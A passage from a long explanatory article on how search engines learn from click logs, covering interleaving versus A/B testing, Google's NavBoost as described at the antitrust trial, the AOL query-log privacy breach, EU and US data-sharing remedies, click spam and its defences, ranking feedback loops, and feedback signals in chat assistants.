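|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches with a click | 63% | 63% | 84% | 94% |
| Searches with a click on the top result | 62% | 71% | 76% | 95% |
| Searches with a satisfied click | 61% | 71% | 87% | 96% |
| Searches with a satisfied click on the top result | 60% | 76% | 82% | 95% |
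| Time to first click | 58% | 53% | 47% | 91% |
| Time to first satisfied click | 59% | 47% | 53% | 88% |

Counting only satisfied clicks helped a lot on the first four measures. It even predicted the plain click measure better than counting all clicks did. But there were only 38 pairs of rankers, so rates up to 68% could be due to chance, and the best rate, 87%, is compatible with a true rate from about 72% to 96%.

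On the two time measures, interleaving agreed with the A/B tests no more often than chance. This may not be a fault in interleaving, because a ranker can attract more satisfied clicks while people take longer to make them. Any method that agrees with one measure must then disagree with the other, so the value of agreeing with an A/B test depends on the measure the test uses. The arXiv experiment is better evidence of whether interleaving can identify the better ranker, because the researchers knew which ranker was worse.

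Online shops have an even stronger reason to save traffic, because purchases are much rarer than clicks. *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* reports ten experiments in which interleaving was 60 times as sensitive as A/B testing, and *Interleaved Online Testing in Large Scale Systems* covers 75 more experiments in online shopping. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that interleaving needed about a fiftieth of the traffic that A/B testing did at Airbnb, an accommodation site whose users typically travel only twice a year. One test ranker moved a random listing to the top of the page. The A/B test took weeks to show that this reduced bookings, while interleaving showed it with one day's data from a fraction of the users.

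In 29 cases where Airbnb had run both an interleaving test and an A/B test, the two pointed in the same direction 82% of the time, and their effect sizes had a correlation of 0.6. Airbnb therefore uses interleaving to choose candidates and A/B tests to make the final decision. Because of this, rankers that did badly in interleaving probably seldom got an A/B test, so the 29 cases may not be typical.

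### Where merging the lists fails

Interleaving can miss a real difference when one list is a shifted copy of the other. Suppose the old ranker returns P, Q, R, S, the new one returns Q, R, S, P, and only R is useful. The new ranker is better because it puts R second instead of third. But in a team draft, P and Q go to opposite teams, and R then goes to whichever ranker wins the second coin toss, so the rankers tie over many searches.

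An older method, balanced interleaving, avoids the tie by crediting a click to the ranker that placed the page higher. In this example, the new ranker placed three of the four pages higher, so someone who clicked at random would give it three-quarters of the credit. Amazon's method adds weights to remove this bias. Zhang and colleagues accept the tie because, in their data, ignoring differences of up to two places predicted A/B results slightly better (a correlation of 0.66) than ignoring only differences of one place (0.64). The evidence is weak because the two correlations are so close.

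Interleaving has a more basic limit. It shows which of two rankers is better but not how good either one is, so both could be bad. The merged list combines results from both rankers, so its clickthrough rate isn't the rate that either would get alone.

Merging also destroys properties of the whole list, such as a deliberate variety of results. One Airbnb ranker accepted a slightly lower chance of booking on some listings to serve a second goal. An A/B test, which showed its results on their own page, found no change in bookings. In the interleaved test, its listings appeared next to the old ranker's more attractive ones, so people chose those, and the new ranker seemed to do serious damage. Airbnb also draws a map from the search results, which a merged list can disrupt. Interleaving can't test changes to page layout, advertising or an answer box, because there are no separate results to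 merge.

Airbnb instead computes both rankers' lists for every search but shows only one, so users see a normal page. When someone books a listing, the system compares where the two rankers placed it and credits the one that ranked it clearly higher. In 30 experiments, the main measure had a correlation of 0.65 with A/B results and needed about a fifteenth of the traffic. However, both rankers use the same person's recent activity, so a ranker that makes better use of this data can benefit from interest that the other ranker's results created.

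### The bug that raised revenue

For everything else, engineers still depend on A/B tests and therefore on choosing a good measure. Some measures can rise even when results get worse. When a bug in a Bing experiment gave users very poor results, queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%.

Kohavi and colleagues explain that people had to search again to find what they wanted, and that they clicked more advertisements because these looked more relevant beside bad results. Both figures were close to goals that Bing's executives had set, for its share of all web queries and its revenue per search, so the bug looked like a great success in the short term.

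To find a better measure, they split the number of queries in a month into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The table uses made-up numbers to show what bad results could do to each part.

| | Users | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Queries per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
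| Normal results | 1 million | 10 | 2.0 | 20 million |
| Bad results, at first | 1 million | 10 | 2.2 | 22 million |
| Bad results, once habits change | 1 million | 8 | 2.2 | 17.6 million |

The number of users can't show which system is better in an A/B test, because the experiment's design fixes the size of each group. Queries per session should usually fall as results improve, since people finish sooner, but it also falls when they give up. That leaves sessions per user, which should rise if satisfied people come back more often. Bing made this measure a key part of its main criterion for judging experiments. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count tasks instead of sessions, but had no good way to tell where one task ended and the next began.

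They don't report how the bug affected sessions per user, so the case doesn't directly show that the new measure would have caught it. Other experiments at Bing do show that people's past experience affects how often they return. After one 47-day test ended, the two groups' sessions per user still differed, and the gap took about three weeks to close. In another test, a bug gave people a very bad experience, and the affected groups hadn't fully recovered three months later.

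### Why return visits are hard to measure

Sessions per user changes slowly because it depends on habit. A user has to notice that the results are better or worse and then have another reason to search. Most ranking changes affect only a few of any user's queries, so they have little effect on how often that user returns.

Running the test for longer doesn't solve this. The width of the confidence interval for a percentage change is roughly proportional to

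CV / √n

where n is the number of users and CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For most measures CV stays the same, so the interval shrinks as more users arrive. For sessions per user, CV grows. A likely reason is that regular users keep adding sessions while many new arrivals have only one, so the spread widens faster than the average. In Bing's data the two effects almost cancelled out, and the ratio changed by less than 10% over 31 days. An experiment that could measure sessions per user to within 1% after a few days could do little better after a month.

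The remedy is to include more users each day, but that exposes more people to a change that might be harmful and leaves fewer users for other experiments.

### When more use means more value

A measure can rise when a product fails if people respond to the failure by doing more of what the measure counts. Queries, clicks and time on a site can all rise this way, because people with an unfinished task usually keep trying for a while. Revenue can too, as Bing found. In *A dirty dozen*, Dmitriev and colleagues (2017) report that misreading measures was a recurring problem across thousands of experiments at Microsoft, and that acting on the misreadings could have cost the business millions of dollars.

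Engineers can check a measure by making the product worse on purpose for a small group of users, as the arXiv researchers did and as Airbnb did with its random listing. If the measure improves, it isn't safe to use as a goal.

Increased use is stronger evidence of a service's value when each use starts with a free choice, meaning that the person has a new need, remembers how the service did last time and could easily go elsewhere. Sessions per user is closer to a count of such choices than queries per session is, but it is still imperfect. Someone who gives up on a search before lunch and tries again afterwards adds two sessions for one need. People who use an engine only because it came with their browser may keep returning to it even if they don't much like it.

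A company can still aim to increase revenue if it adds a guardrail metric, a second measure that a change must not harm. Kohavi and colleagues recommend increasing revenue only when this doesn't reduce engagement measures such as sessions per user. The guardrail has to be sensitive enough to detect the harm. If a test can measure sessions per user only to within 1%, a change that raises revenue but reduces sessions by 0.5% will usually pass, and ten more changes like it usually will too. A stricter rule would approve a change only when the confidence interval rules out a loss larger than the company will accept, but this again requires very large groups.

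## How Google uses click logs and who else may have them

Search companies have published a lot about how they test rankers but much less about how clicks affect the results people see. Most of what outsiders know about Google's practice comes from the antitrust case that the US government and a group of states brought against the company in 2020. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023) records Pandu Nayak, one of Google's senior search engineers, describing the ranking system under cross-examination. He later discussed the system with an expert witness for Google, and notes of that conversation became an exhibit, the US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025).

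### NavBoost

One of Google's ranking signals, called NavBoost, is a very large table of how often users clicked a particular document for a particular query, broken down by location and device type. Location matters because someone who types "football" in Manchester probably wants different pages from someone in Dallas. The table covers the most recent 13 months, and some version of it has existed since about 2005. A companion signal called Glue does the same for everything on the results page other than the web links.

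Nayak agreed that NavBoost "memorizes" past clicks. Because it is a table of counts, it has no data on a new page or a new query, and he gave this as one reason why Google could not rely on NavBoost alone. Google uses it fairly early, while narrowing down the pages that match a query.

| Stage | Documents left | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from the index | Tens of thousands | The words of the query, with pages likely to be good looked up first |
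| Core ranking | Several hundred | NavBoost, the match with the topic, links from other pages, location and other signals |
| Deep learning | The same few hundred, with adjusted scores | Neural networks |
| Results page | The links and features shown | The final scores, and for the other features, Glue and further signals |

A page that scores poorly in the core ranking usually never reaches the neural networks, so clicks can affect which pages the networks score. One of the networks, RankEmbed, can also retrieve pages itself.

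According to the exhibit, Google has more than 100 raw signals and combines them into a smaller number of top-level signals by adding up their logarithms, each with its own weight. With a logarithm, an increase from 10 to 20 counts as much as an increase from 1,000 to 2,000. The public version doesn't include the weights. Nayak repeatedly called NavBoost one factor among several, which is plausible, but he was testifying for a company accused of benefiting unfairly from its data.

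### Raters and Google's public statements

Google's staff had long played down the role of clicks. In a 2019 Reddit Q&A, Gary Illyes of Google's search team dismissed theories about dwell time and clickthrough rate as mostly made up. That seems inconsistent with a signal that counts clicks for each query and document. Illyes may have meant only the theories then popular among marketers, but his answer would still have misled a website owner who relied on it. Google has, however, acknowledged in its public guide to search that it uses anonymised interaction data to estimate relevance.

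The exhibit does support a weaker version of Google's public position. Google avoids "simply predicting clicks" because clicks are easy to manipulate and are a poor proxy for a better experience. Its ranker therefore uses clicks as evidence but does not aim for a high click rate, much as in Agichtein and colleagues' 2006 experiment at Microsoft.

Google also encountered position bias. Nayak's example was the query "currency conversion", where the first result might be reasonable but no better than the second. The early signal, which compared a link's clicks with its impressions, would have reinforced the existing order, so an engineer developed a version that took position into account. The exhibit doesn't include details of the correction.

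Human raters provide a check on these signals, and Google trains some of its ranking models on their scores. In 2017 Google cut the click history NavBoost uses from 18 months to 13. Before a change like this, raters compare the old and new results side by side and pick the better set. Google also ran a live test that showed users results from both versions, interleaved. The two tests have different weaknesses, so a change that passes both is less likely to be a mistake.

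### Rare queries and the size of the log

The plaintiffs argued that Google's popularity gave it data that no rival could match, and that the data kept it ahead. In the August 2024 ruling that found Google had illegally maintained its monopoly, Judge Amit Mehta observed that 13 months of Google's user data equaled more than 17 years of Microsoft Bing's. By that measure, Google was collecting data nearly 16 times as fast as Bing.

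This matters for rare queries, but hardly at all for one like "facebook", for which both companies have far more clicks than they need. Suppose people type a query 320 times on Google in 13 months and 20 times on the smaller engine, and the true clickthrough rate of some result is 30%. Google's estimate will usually be within about 5 percentage points of that rate, and the smaller engine's within about 20. If Google receives a query only 16 times, the smaller engine will receive it about once on average. Splitting the counts by location and device leaves both companies with even less data for each estimate.

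The ruling also cited an analysis of 3.7 million distinct queries, of which 93% had appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. If every query were typed just once, the difference in traffic alone would give a split of about 94% to 6%, so the figures mainly confirm that most distinct queries are rare and that people type most of them on Google.

Google replied that more data brings diminishing returns. The 2017 change to NavBoost is evidence for this, because Google cut the click history from 18 months to 13, giving up more than a quarter of it. But the change is weak evidence about a rival with far less data. In the position-based model and most others, the random error of an estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. Google's cut makes that error about 18% larger, while having a sixteenth of the data makes it four times as large. Google also dropped the oldest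 clicks, some of which would have pointed to out-of-date pages.

A better argument, from the exhibit, is that Google's newer machine-learning models have used less and less data, such as 90 or 60 days' worth, and that Google trained RankEmbed on a sample from a single month. But a month of Google's traffic is more than a year of Bing's, and according to the same exhibit, RankEmbed can perform poorly on rare queries, which are the ones in dispute.

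The notes also include a claim that a few hundred pairs of queries and results would be enough to approximate some of Google's signals. Google's side made it to show how easily competitors could copy its work. A competitor that imitates Google's rankings is still using what Google learned from Google's users, so the claim doesn't show that a search engine can work without logs.

Language models may have weakened the argument about scale more than anything Google said at trial. A small search engine needs no users to buy labels generated by a language model, and in tests by Yu, Bi and colleagues, such labels were more useful than clicks except on frequent queries.

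### The AOL release

A company could publish its search logs or share them with competitors. In August 2006, the research division of AOL, then a large American internet provider, published about 20 million queries for academics to study. Some 650,000 users had typed them over three months. The file included the users' clicks, and AOL had replaced each user's name with a number.

Each user's number stayed the same across queries, so anyone could read one person's searches in order. Within days, two reporters from The New York Times had identified user 4417749. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, a small town in Georgia, homes sold in a nearby subdivision, and several people with the surname Arnold. The reporters found Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed that the searches were hers. She had also searched for medical conditions, some of them for friends.

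No single one of those queries would have identified her. Thousands of people could have searched for landscapers in Lilburn, and the surname is common. She could be identified because all her queries were listed under the same number, which also meant that every private thing she had typed could then be linked to her name. AOL withdrew the file and apologised, but other people had already copied it.

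One way to protect users' privacy in a query log is to remove the links between their queries, but this also removes the query chains that show whether a search succeeded. Another is to leave out unusual queries, but those are the ones small search engines need most.

### Google's European dataset

The Digital Markets Act, a European Union law for very large online platforms, requires Google to offer rival search engines its ranking, query, click and view data, with users' personal data anonymised. In March 2024 Google began to license a dataset for this purpose, and to anonymise it, Google mainly left queries out. According to Rijo's (2026) summary of the European Commission's full decision, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, a query entered the dataset only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. Figures for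 a result appeared only if at least five signed-in users had seen it in the same country on the same type of device.

The rule removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. A unique query counts once however many people type it, so the share of all searches removed must have been smaller. But if Google's 16-to-1 advantage over Bing held for every query, a query that 30 people had typed on Google would have reached Bing about twice. Google's dataset therefore left out the queries rivals most needed, those on which they had almost no clicks, while keeping queries on which they already had some. A rule based on identical text would remove even more from chat logs, because people seldom repeat a prompt word for word.

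The remaining data was also hard to correct for position bias. For each result, the dataset gave the number of impressions, the number of clicks and the average rank. Suppose a page has an average rank of 3 and a clickthrough rate of 0.18, and the chance that a user examines a result is 1 divided by its position. The dataset doesn't show whether the page was always third or was first half the time and fifth the other half. In the first case, its relevance is 0.18/0.33 = 0.54. In the second, users examined it 60% of the time on average, so its relevance is 0.18/0.60 = 0.30.

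The Commission reports no meaningful uptake. On 16 July 2026 it adopted a decision that specifies what Google must share and how. The table compares the old dataset with the new rules.

| | Google's dataset | The Commission's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Queries left out | Those typed by fewer than 30 signed-in users | Those that contain rare terms, such as full names or passwords, or are unusually long |
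| User behaviour | Clicks | Clicks, other actions on the results page, and durations in broad bands |
| Age of the data | 4.5 months on average | As fresh as technically feasible, but at least seven days |
| Longest access | Three years | Five years |
| AI chatbots with search | Excluded | Admitted |

Under the new rules, whether a query can stay in the data depends on how common its words are, not on how many people typed it. A search like "why does my bicycle squeak after rain" could stay even if only one person ever made it, because all its words are common. Google must remove account names, internet addresses and exact times so that nobody can easily tell which queries came from the same user. This requirement addresses the AOL problem. Google must also make details such as location less precise until each user shares the same location, device type and language with at least 999 others.

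The price is that a rival can learn from clicks and, roughly, from how long people stayed, but not from query chains.

In addition to these technical steps, the Commission requires recipients to keep the data apart from their other datasets, not to try to identify anyone, and to pass an independent audit before they get access and every year afterwards. They need at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and either two years of offering search there or, if they are newer, more than €50 million in investment. Chatbot companies may use the data to improve the search that supplies their answers, but not to train general-purpose AI models.

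Sharing is due to start in January 2027. *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google appealed to the General Court of the European Union in September 2026, arguing that the decision forces it to hand over private searches without sufficient anonymisation. The appeal doesn't automatically suspend the decision. Nick Fox, a Google executive, also warned that hackers could steal the queries once they leave the company's data centres. Audits reduce that risk but don't remove it. Since contracts don't bind hackers, protection after a theft would depend entirely on how well the technical steps had worked. The Commission will review the measures every two years and can reopen the decision if new tests show that the anonymisation is too weak.

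### The remedy in the United States

In September 2025 Mehta ordered Google to share some of its search index and user data with "qualified competitors". He refused to include advertising data because the plaintiffs hadn't shown how sharing it would increase competition (US District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, December 2025). The remedies last six years, according to Fortune (2025).

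AI companies can also be qualified competitors. The court saw chatbots as a new threat to ordinary search engines and did not want Google to extend its dominance to that market. A qualified competitor must meet security standards, accept regular privacy audits, pose no risk to national security and have a plan to invest and compete. The court agreed to Google's request that competitors be recertified every year, because the data might already have been misused by the time an audit found a problem. It expected companies such as Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to qualify easily.

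Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to suspend the data sharing during the appeal. The Justice Department and the states appealed in February. Mehta refused the suspension in May because sharing was still months away and nobody could yet say what harm it might do, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). He left Google free to ask again, and the Justice Department must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access.

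The appeals court had not scheduled a hearing when the US Department of Justice filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) on 21 October. Both sides have asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

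## Manipulated clicks and rankings that reinforce themselves

One reason Google gave for not simply predicting clicks was that clicks are easy to manipulate. Outsiders can fake them, and publishers can attract real ones with exaggerated titles. Even without manipulation, people can click only what the engine shows them, so an engine that learns from clicks partly learns from its own earlier rankings.

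### Faked clicks

Someone who wants to promote a page can repeatedly search for a query and click the page, by hand or with a program. *Adversarial Web Search*, a survey of such tactics, describes the reverse, in which someone searches for a product, skips a competitor's advertisement and clicks elsewhere to make the advertisement look unattractive.

As with Direct Hit's early correction, adjusting for position bias can increase the effect of fake clicks. Suppose a page in tenth place gets 5 clicks from 1,000 impressions, and 5% of users examine that position. With inverse propensity weighting, each click counts as 20, and the page's estimated relevance is 0.10. Twenty fake searches, each with a click on the page, raise the estimate to 0.49. If the same page were in first place with 100 real clicks, the twenty fakes would raise its estimate only from 0.10 to 0.12. Clipping the weights at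 five would hold the tenth-place estimate to 0.12 but bring back position bias.

The simplest defence is to count each user only once for each query and result. *A Large-scale Study of Automated Web Search Traffic* (Buehrer, Stokes and Chellapilla, 2008) looked at about 100 million requests that a large search engine received on one day in August 2007. One user repeated the same search 1,892 times and clicked a result 1,874 times, all of which would count as one vote under this rule.

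The limit depends on how well the engine can recognise users. Buehrer and colleagues used cookies, small files that a site stores in the browser, but some people block them. Internet addresses are an alternative, though many people can share one. An engine also can't ignore everyone without cookies. On one day, 19.3 million addresses sent searches only from users without cookies, and over 99% of those addresses sent between 2 and 100 queries, which looked like the activity of ordinary people.

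A second defence is to discard sessions that no human could plausibly have produced. One user in the 2007 data searched about every seven seconds from midnight to 6 a.m. and about every thirty seconds for the rest of the day. Another sent 428 requests from 38 cities in four hours. Other signs of automation include queries in alphabetical order and queries nearly all three or four letters long. According to *Adversarial Web Search*, a classifier based on features like these separated normal from automated sessions with over 90% accuracy.

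Some logs mix human and automated queries from the same machine. One user searched for "pottery barn" and similar shops for seven minutes, clicked four results, and then sent 6,529 queries in three hours without a click. Buehrer and colleagues suggest that people who run automated query programs often use the search engine themselves from the same machine. Discarding everything from that machine would lose a real shopper's clicks.

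Much automated traffic comes from programs that check where a client's site ranks, and most automated traffic is unrelated to promoting pages through clicks. Rank-checking programs seldom click, but they can still distort clickthrough rates by adding impressions. If people search for something 1,000 times and click a result 300 times, 300 automated searches without a click reduce its clickthrough rate from 0.30 to 0.23. Programs that page deep into the results add impressions to results that few people reach, which may make those results look less attractive than they are.

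Careful attackers spread their clicks over many machines. Buehrer and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of ClickBot.A, a program for defrauding advertisers that ran on over 100,000 computers and clicked at most twenty items from each. A limit per user hardly affects such an attack, and no single machine looks odd. *SBotMiner* therefore looks for groups of machines that behave alike. In sampled data from two months, it found 123 million page views from such groups, or 3.8% of all traffic. A Google patent, *Detecting click spam* (Diligenti and Federici, 2014), describes giving the ranker a measure of deviation from normal patterns, though this doesn't show that Google used the method.

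### How much fake clicks can change a ranking

Pooling many users' clicks also dilutes fake clicks. In *Are Click-through Data Adequate for Learning Web Search Rankings?*, Dou, Song and colleagues (2008) tested this on 10,000 training queries from a commercial engine. They trained a ranker to prefer whichever of two pages had more clicks. Then they picked pages that nobody had clicked and gave each one 100 million fake clicks, more than any page had actually received.

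With one fake favourite in half of the queries, the ranker's NDCG for the top five results fell by only 0.005, and it still outperformed a ranker trained on human grades. The size of the fake counts made no difference, because the method considered only which page had more clicks. Each query had about 58 pages, so a fake favourite won about 57 of more than 500 comparisons. Roughly 6% of all comparisons in the training set were fake.

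The test is less reassuring than it sounds. Dou and colleagues chose the spammed pages at random, so the pages had little in common for the ranker to learn. One spammer's pages may well resemble each other. They also measured average quality on other queries and did not measure whether the promoted pages rose. An attacker usually cares about one page and a few queries, and can succeed without changing the average. Fake clicks add directly to the promoted page's count in a system such as NavBoost, which is a table of clicks for each query and page.

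*Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models* (2023) reaches a gloomier conclusion about rankers that adjust as clicks arrive. It presents an efficient attack on any "no-regret" ranker, meaning one whose average performance approaches that of the best fixed ranking over time. Such a ranker is designed to settle on the ranking that clicks favour, so someone who controls enough of the clicks can choose that ranking. The attacks were effective and required little manipulation on both synthetic and real-world data, and the paper leaves robust rankers to future work. But its attacker can alter the click feedback that the ranker receives, and so has more power than an outsider who can only add clicks.

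None of these studies measures how far fake clicks have moved a page on a working search engine. In *Query Chains* (2005), Radlinski and Joachims listed malicious clicks as a question for future study. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Learning from Implicit Feedback*, they simulated users because they knew of no way to add realistic noise to real click data. Search companies could measure the effect from their own logs, but publishing the results would help attackers learn what works.

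Engines can also make successful manipulation less valuable. The Noisy Channel's *Disincenting Spam* (2008) discusses an argument that personalised results would discourage spam. If different people see different rankings, there is no single first place to capture. The drawback is that each ranking then depends on fewer people's clicks.

### Titles written for the click

Publishers can manipulate rankings without fake clicks. They write their own titles and can keep whichever wording draws the most visitors, so a ranker that rewards clicks will encourage titles that oversell the page. Filtering out bots doesn't help, because the clicks come from interested people who find out only afterward that the title oversold the page.

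If people keep coming back to the results within a few seconds of clicking, the title probably misled them. The 30-second rule for satisfied clicks is attractive partly because it excludes these quick returns. Rather than using a fixed cutoff, *A Noise-aware Click Model for Web Search* estimates how noisy each click is as evidence of relevance and gives noisier clicks less influence. This improved both click prediction and ranking on a very large dataset.

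Once publishers know that time on a page counts, they can try to increase that too. A recipe site can put the ingredients below a long personal story. A news site can spread one article over six pages, which lengthens the visit as the search engine's servers measure it. Here are three made-up pages, each shown 1,000 times in the same position.

| Page | Clicks | Clicks of 30 seconds or more | People who found the answer |
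|---|---|---|---|
| Short, accurate page | 200 | 60 | 180 |
| Misleading title | 350 | 40 | 20 |
| Padded page | 250 | 200 | 170 |

Ranking by clicks puts the page with the misleading title first. Ranking by satisfied clicks puts that page last, but it puts the padded page first. The short page helped the most people, yet it gets less than a third as many satisfied clicks as the padded one.

Kim and colleagues compared each visit with the normal time for that type of page, but this would help against padding only while padding is unusual. If most recipe sites pad their pages, the normal time for recipes goes up, and a quick visit to a page that gives the answer at once looks like a failure.

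Signals that the publisher doesn't control are harder to fake. A site can delay its readers, but it can't easily stop them from rewording their query when they return to the search engine. *Adversarial Web Search* also cites research in which spam sites got nearly all their visits from search engines, and their visitors looked at few pages and rarely followed links. Splitting an article over six pages can raise the number of pages viewed, but a publisher would have to fake several of these patterns at once.

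### Two equal pages and a lucky start

Suppose pages A and B are equally good, and 30% of the people who look at either one click it. Everyone looks at the first result and 40% look at the second. The engine ranks the pages by total clicks, and A happens to start first. After 1,000 searches, A will have about 300 clicks and B about 120. After 10,000, they will have about 3,000 and 1,200. The growing gap looks like stronger evidence that A is better, but it comes entirely from the ranking.

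B's only real chance is early on, when a few lucky clicks can still put it ahead. If the engine swaps the pages as soon as B leads, the chance that this ever happens is

(0.7 × 0.12) / (0.3 × 0.88) = 0.32

The numerator is the chance that a search produces a click on B but not A, and the denominator is the chance of a click on A but not B. Allowing for later swaps, A ends up permanently in first place about 71% of the time.

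A better page can also get stuck in second place. If 50% of the people who look at B click it, B still gets only 200 clicks per 1,000 searches there, while A gets 300. The worse page, A, then stays on top permanently in about 42% of cases.

Inverse propensity weighting breaks this loop. In the first example, it divides B's 120 clicks by 0.4, which gives 300, the same as A. But it can't help a page that the engine never shows, and most new pages start out unshown.

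### How long a new page has to wait

Cho and Roy (2004), in *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*, studied the same kind of loop in links. Engines such as Google ranked pages partly by how many other pages linked to them, and people are more likely to link to pages they have found through a search. Cho and Roy downloaded 154 websites twice, seven months apart, and compared the 7.8 million pages that appeared both times. The 20% of pages with the most links at the start gained over 70% of the new links, while the bottom 60% gained almost none.

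That pattern alone doesn't prove that search engines were responsible, since well-known pages would attract more links in any case. Cho and Roy therefore compared two mathematical models. In one, people find pages only by following links, and a page's visits are proportional to its popularity P, the share of users who like it. In the other, people find pages only through a search engine that ranks by popularity. Using data on clicks and links, they estimated that

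visits ∝ rank^(−3/2) and rank ∝ P^(−3/2), so visits ∝ P^(9/4)

If one page is nine times as popular as another, it gets nine times as many visits in the model where people follow links and 140 times as many in the model where they rely on search. An excellent new page took 66 times as long to become popular when people relied on search as when they followed links (1,650 units of time, compared with under 25).

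The figure of 66 is for a page that one in 100 million users liked at the start. Cho and Roy's formulas give very different results for other starting points. In this table, a page counts as popular when 99% of users like it.

| Users who like the page at first | Following links | Search only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 23 | 1,650 |
| 1 in 10 million | 21 | 93 |
| 1 in 1 million | 18 | 5 |

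If the page starts with an audience a hundred times larger, search makes it popular sooner. The model is therefore better evidence that obscure pages can get stuck than that search slows new pages down by any particular factor. It also assumes that everyone sees the same ranking and that the ranking depends only on popularity.

### Giving unproven pages a chance

A search engine can find out whether an unknown page is good by showing it to some users. *Shuffling a Stacked Deck* (Pandey, Roy and colleagues, 2005) proposes inserting such pages into the results at random. Pages that no monitored user has visited go into a separate pool. For each position in the results, the engine flips a weighted coin to decide whether to show the next established page or a random one from the pool.

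This is an example of the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Each place given to an unknown page might reveal a better result for everyone who searches later, but the person searching now probably gets a worse one. Pandey and colleagues recommended giving about 10% of places to unvisited pages and leaving the top result alone, so that someone who types "Carnegie Mellon" still gets the university's home page. In their simulations, this raised the average quality of the pages people visited in most of the communities they tried. It made little difference in communities where the average page already got 1,000 visits a day, because people found the good pages without help.

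They also ran a 45-day test with 962 volunteers, who visited a site with several thousand jokes and quotations. They told the volunteers that the items were listed from funniest to least funny according to users' ratings. One randomly chosen group saw a plain popularity ranking, while the other saw a ranking with new items inserted just below position 20. The share of votes that called an item funny was about 60% higher in the second group.

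That is a large effect for a small change, but jokes suit the method unusually well. People read many jokes in one visit, can judge each in seconds and lose little if one is bad. By contrast, someone with a medical question usually wants one good answer and may not recognise a bad one.

Under the proposed rule, a page also leaves the pool as soon as one monitored user visits it. In the simulations, that visit gave the page a popularity score in line with its true quality. In reality, one visit is very weak evidence of quality. An engine could instead keep testing a page until its estimated relevance was reasonably certain, which would take more impressions.

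Spammers can also take advantage of exploration. If every new page gets some impressions, someone who creates 10,000 worthless pages gets some for each of them. A search engine would need to filter new pages first, and any filter that relies on a site's reputation brings back some of the advantage established sites have.

### Evidence of a weaker loop

*Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias* (Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues, 2006) compared such models with data on actual visits. The researchers used Yahoo to count the links to 28,164 sites and estimated each site's traffic with Alexa, which recorded the browsing of people who had installed its toolbar. Traffic rose more slowly than links, whereas it should have risen faster if search engines greatly favoured popular sites.

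| | Traffic is proportional to | Effect of ten times as many links |
|---|---|---|
| People only follow links | links^1 | 10 times the traffic |
| Simple search model | links^1.8 | 63 times |
| Observed, for much of the range | links^0.8 | About 6 times |

Fortunato and colleagues explain this by what people search for. A narrow query such as "repair 1970s Dutch bicycle hub" matches few pages, so an obscure page can easily come first. The simple model leaves this out because it treats the web as one list with the most popular pages at the top. When they added a realistic mix of broad and narrow queries, the model closely matched the observed traffic.

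Toolbar users may not be typical, and the traffic data include visits that had nothing to do with search. The comparison also covers a single period, so it doesn't show how new sites fare over time. Fortunato and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that people may be less inclined to link to sites that are already easy to find.

Small sites face less competition on narrow queries, but the feedback loop still operates within each query. If two equally good pages explain how to repair the hub, the one shown first will collect more clicks. With so few searches, the order may also take years to change, whether through luck or evidence.

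### When software does the searching

Buehrer and colleagues counted a search as legitimate only if a human had typed it to find information, and treated everything else as automated traffic. AI agents don't fit this division, because an agent that looks for a hotel on someone's behalf is a program searching to meet a person's need. There seem to be no public measurements of what share of the clicks in today's logs comes from agents, and the bot figures from the 2000s can't be used to estimate it, because they come from much simpler programs with different purposes.

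Agents could make the usual corrections for position bias inaccurate even if all their choices are sensible. Suppose 20% of people look at the fifth result, while agents read every result on the page. If agents make 10% of the searches, the average examination probability for fifth place is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28. A page in fifth place with a relevance of 0.30 then gets a clickthrough rate of 0.28 × 0.30 = 0.084. An engine that still uses the human figure of 0.2 will estimate the page's relevance at 0.084 / 0.2 = 0.42, and so rank it above an equally good page in first place.

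Dwell time would be unreliable too. An agent might read a useful page in under a second, which would count as a failure under the 30-second rule. It might also open five results at once, before judging any of them.

The defences against fake clicks might also remove agents' clicks, since agents can search fast, at any hour and with regular timing. If one company runs agents for thousands of customers from the same few internet addresses, a limit per address would count only a few clicks from all those customers combined. But an agent that works inside its owner's browser shares the owner's cookie, so the engine may treat both as one person. Buehrer and colleagues didn't try to separate human and automated searches that shared a cookie.

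If agents identified themselves, an engine could fit a separate click model to their searches. But anyone faking clicks could then pose as an agent or a person, depending on whose clicks the engine weighted more heavily.

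## Which lessons about bias carry over to chat assistants

Chat assistants usually give one answer instead of a list to choose from, so their logs contain almost nothing like a click on a search result. Ratings are rare too. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) covers nine weeks of activity on Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers. The 372 developers in the sample had about 36,000 exchanges with it and rated about 200 of them (0.6%) with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

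### What stands in for a click

Companies that want more feedback than this have to interpret what people do with an answer, and each of the usual signals has at least two plausible meanings.

| Action | If the answer was good | If the answer was bad | Nearest signal in search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | The user wants to use the text | The user wants to check it elsewhere | A click with a long visit |
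| Regenerating | The user is curious about alternatives | The user wants a replacement | Going back to the results |
| Editing | The text was worth building on | The text contained mistakes | None |
| Rephrasing | The user has thought of a better question | The assistant misunderstood | Query reformulation |
| Thanking | The task is done | The user is being polite | None |
| Leaving | The user has what they need | The user has given up | Abandonment |
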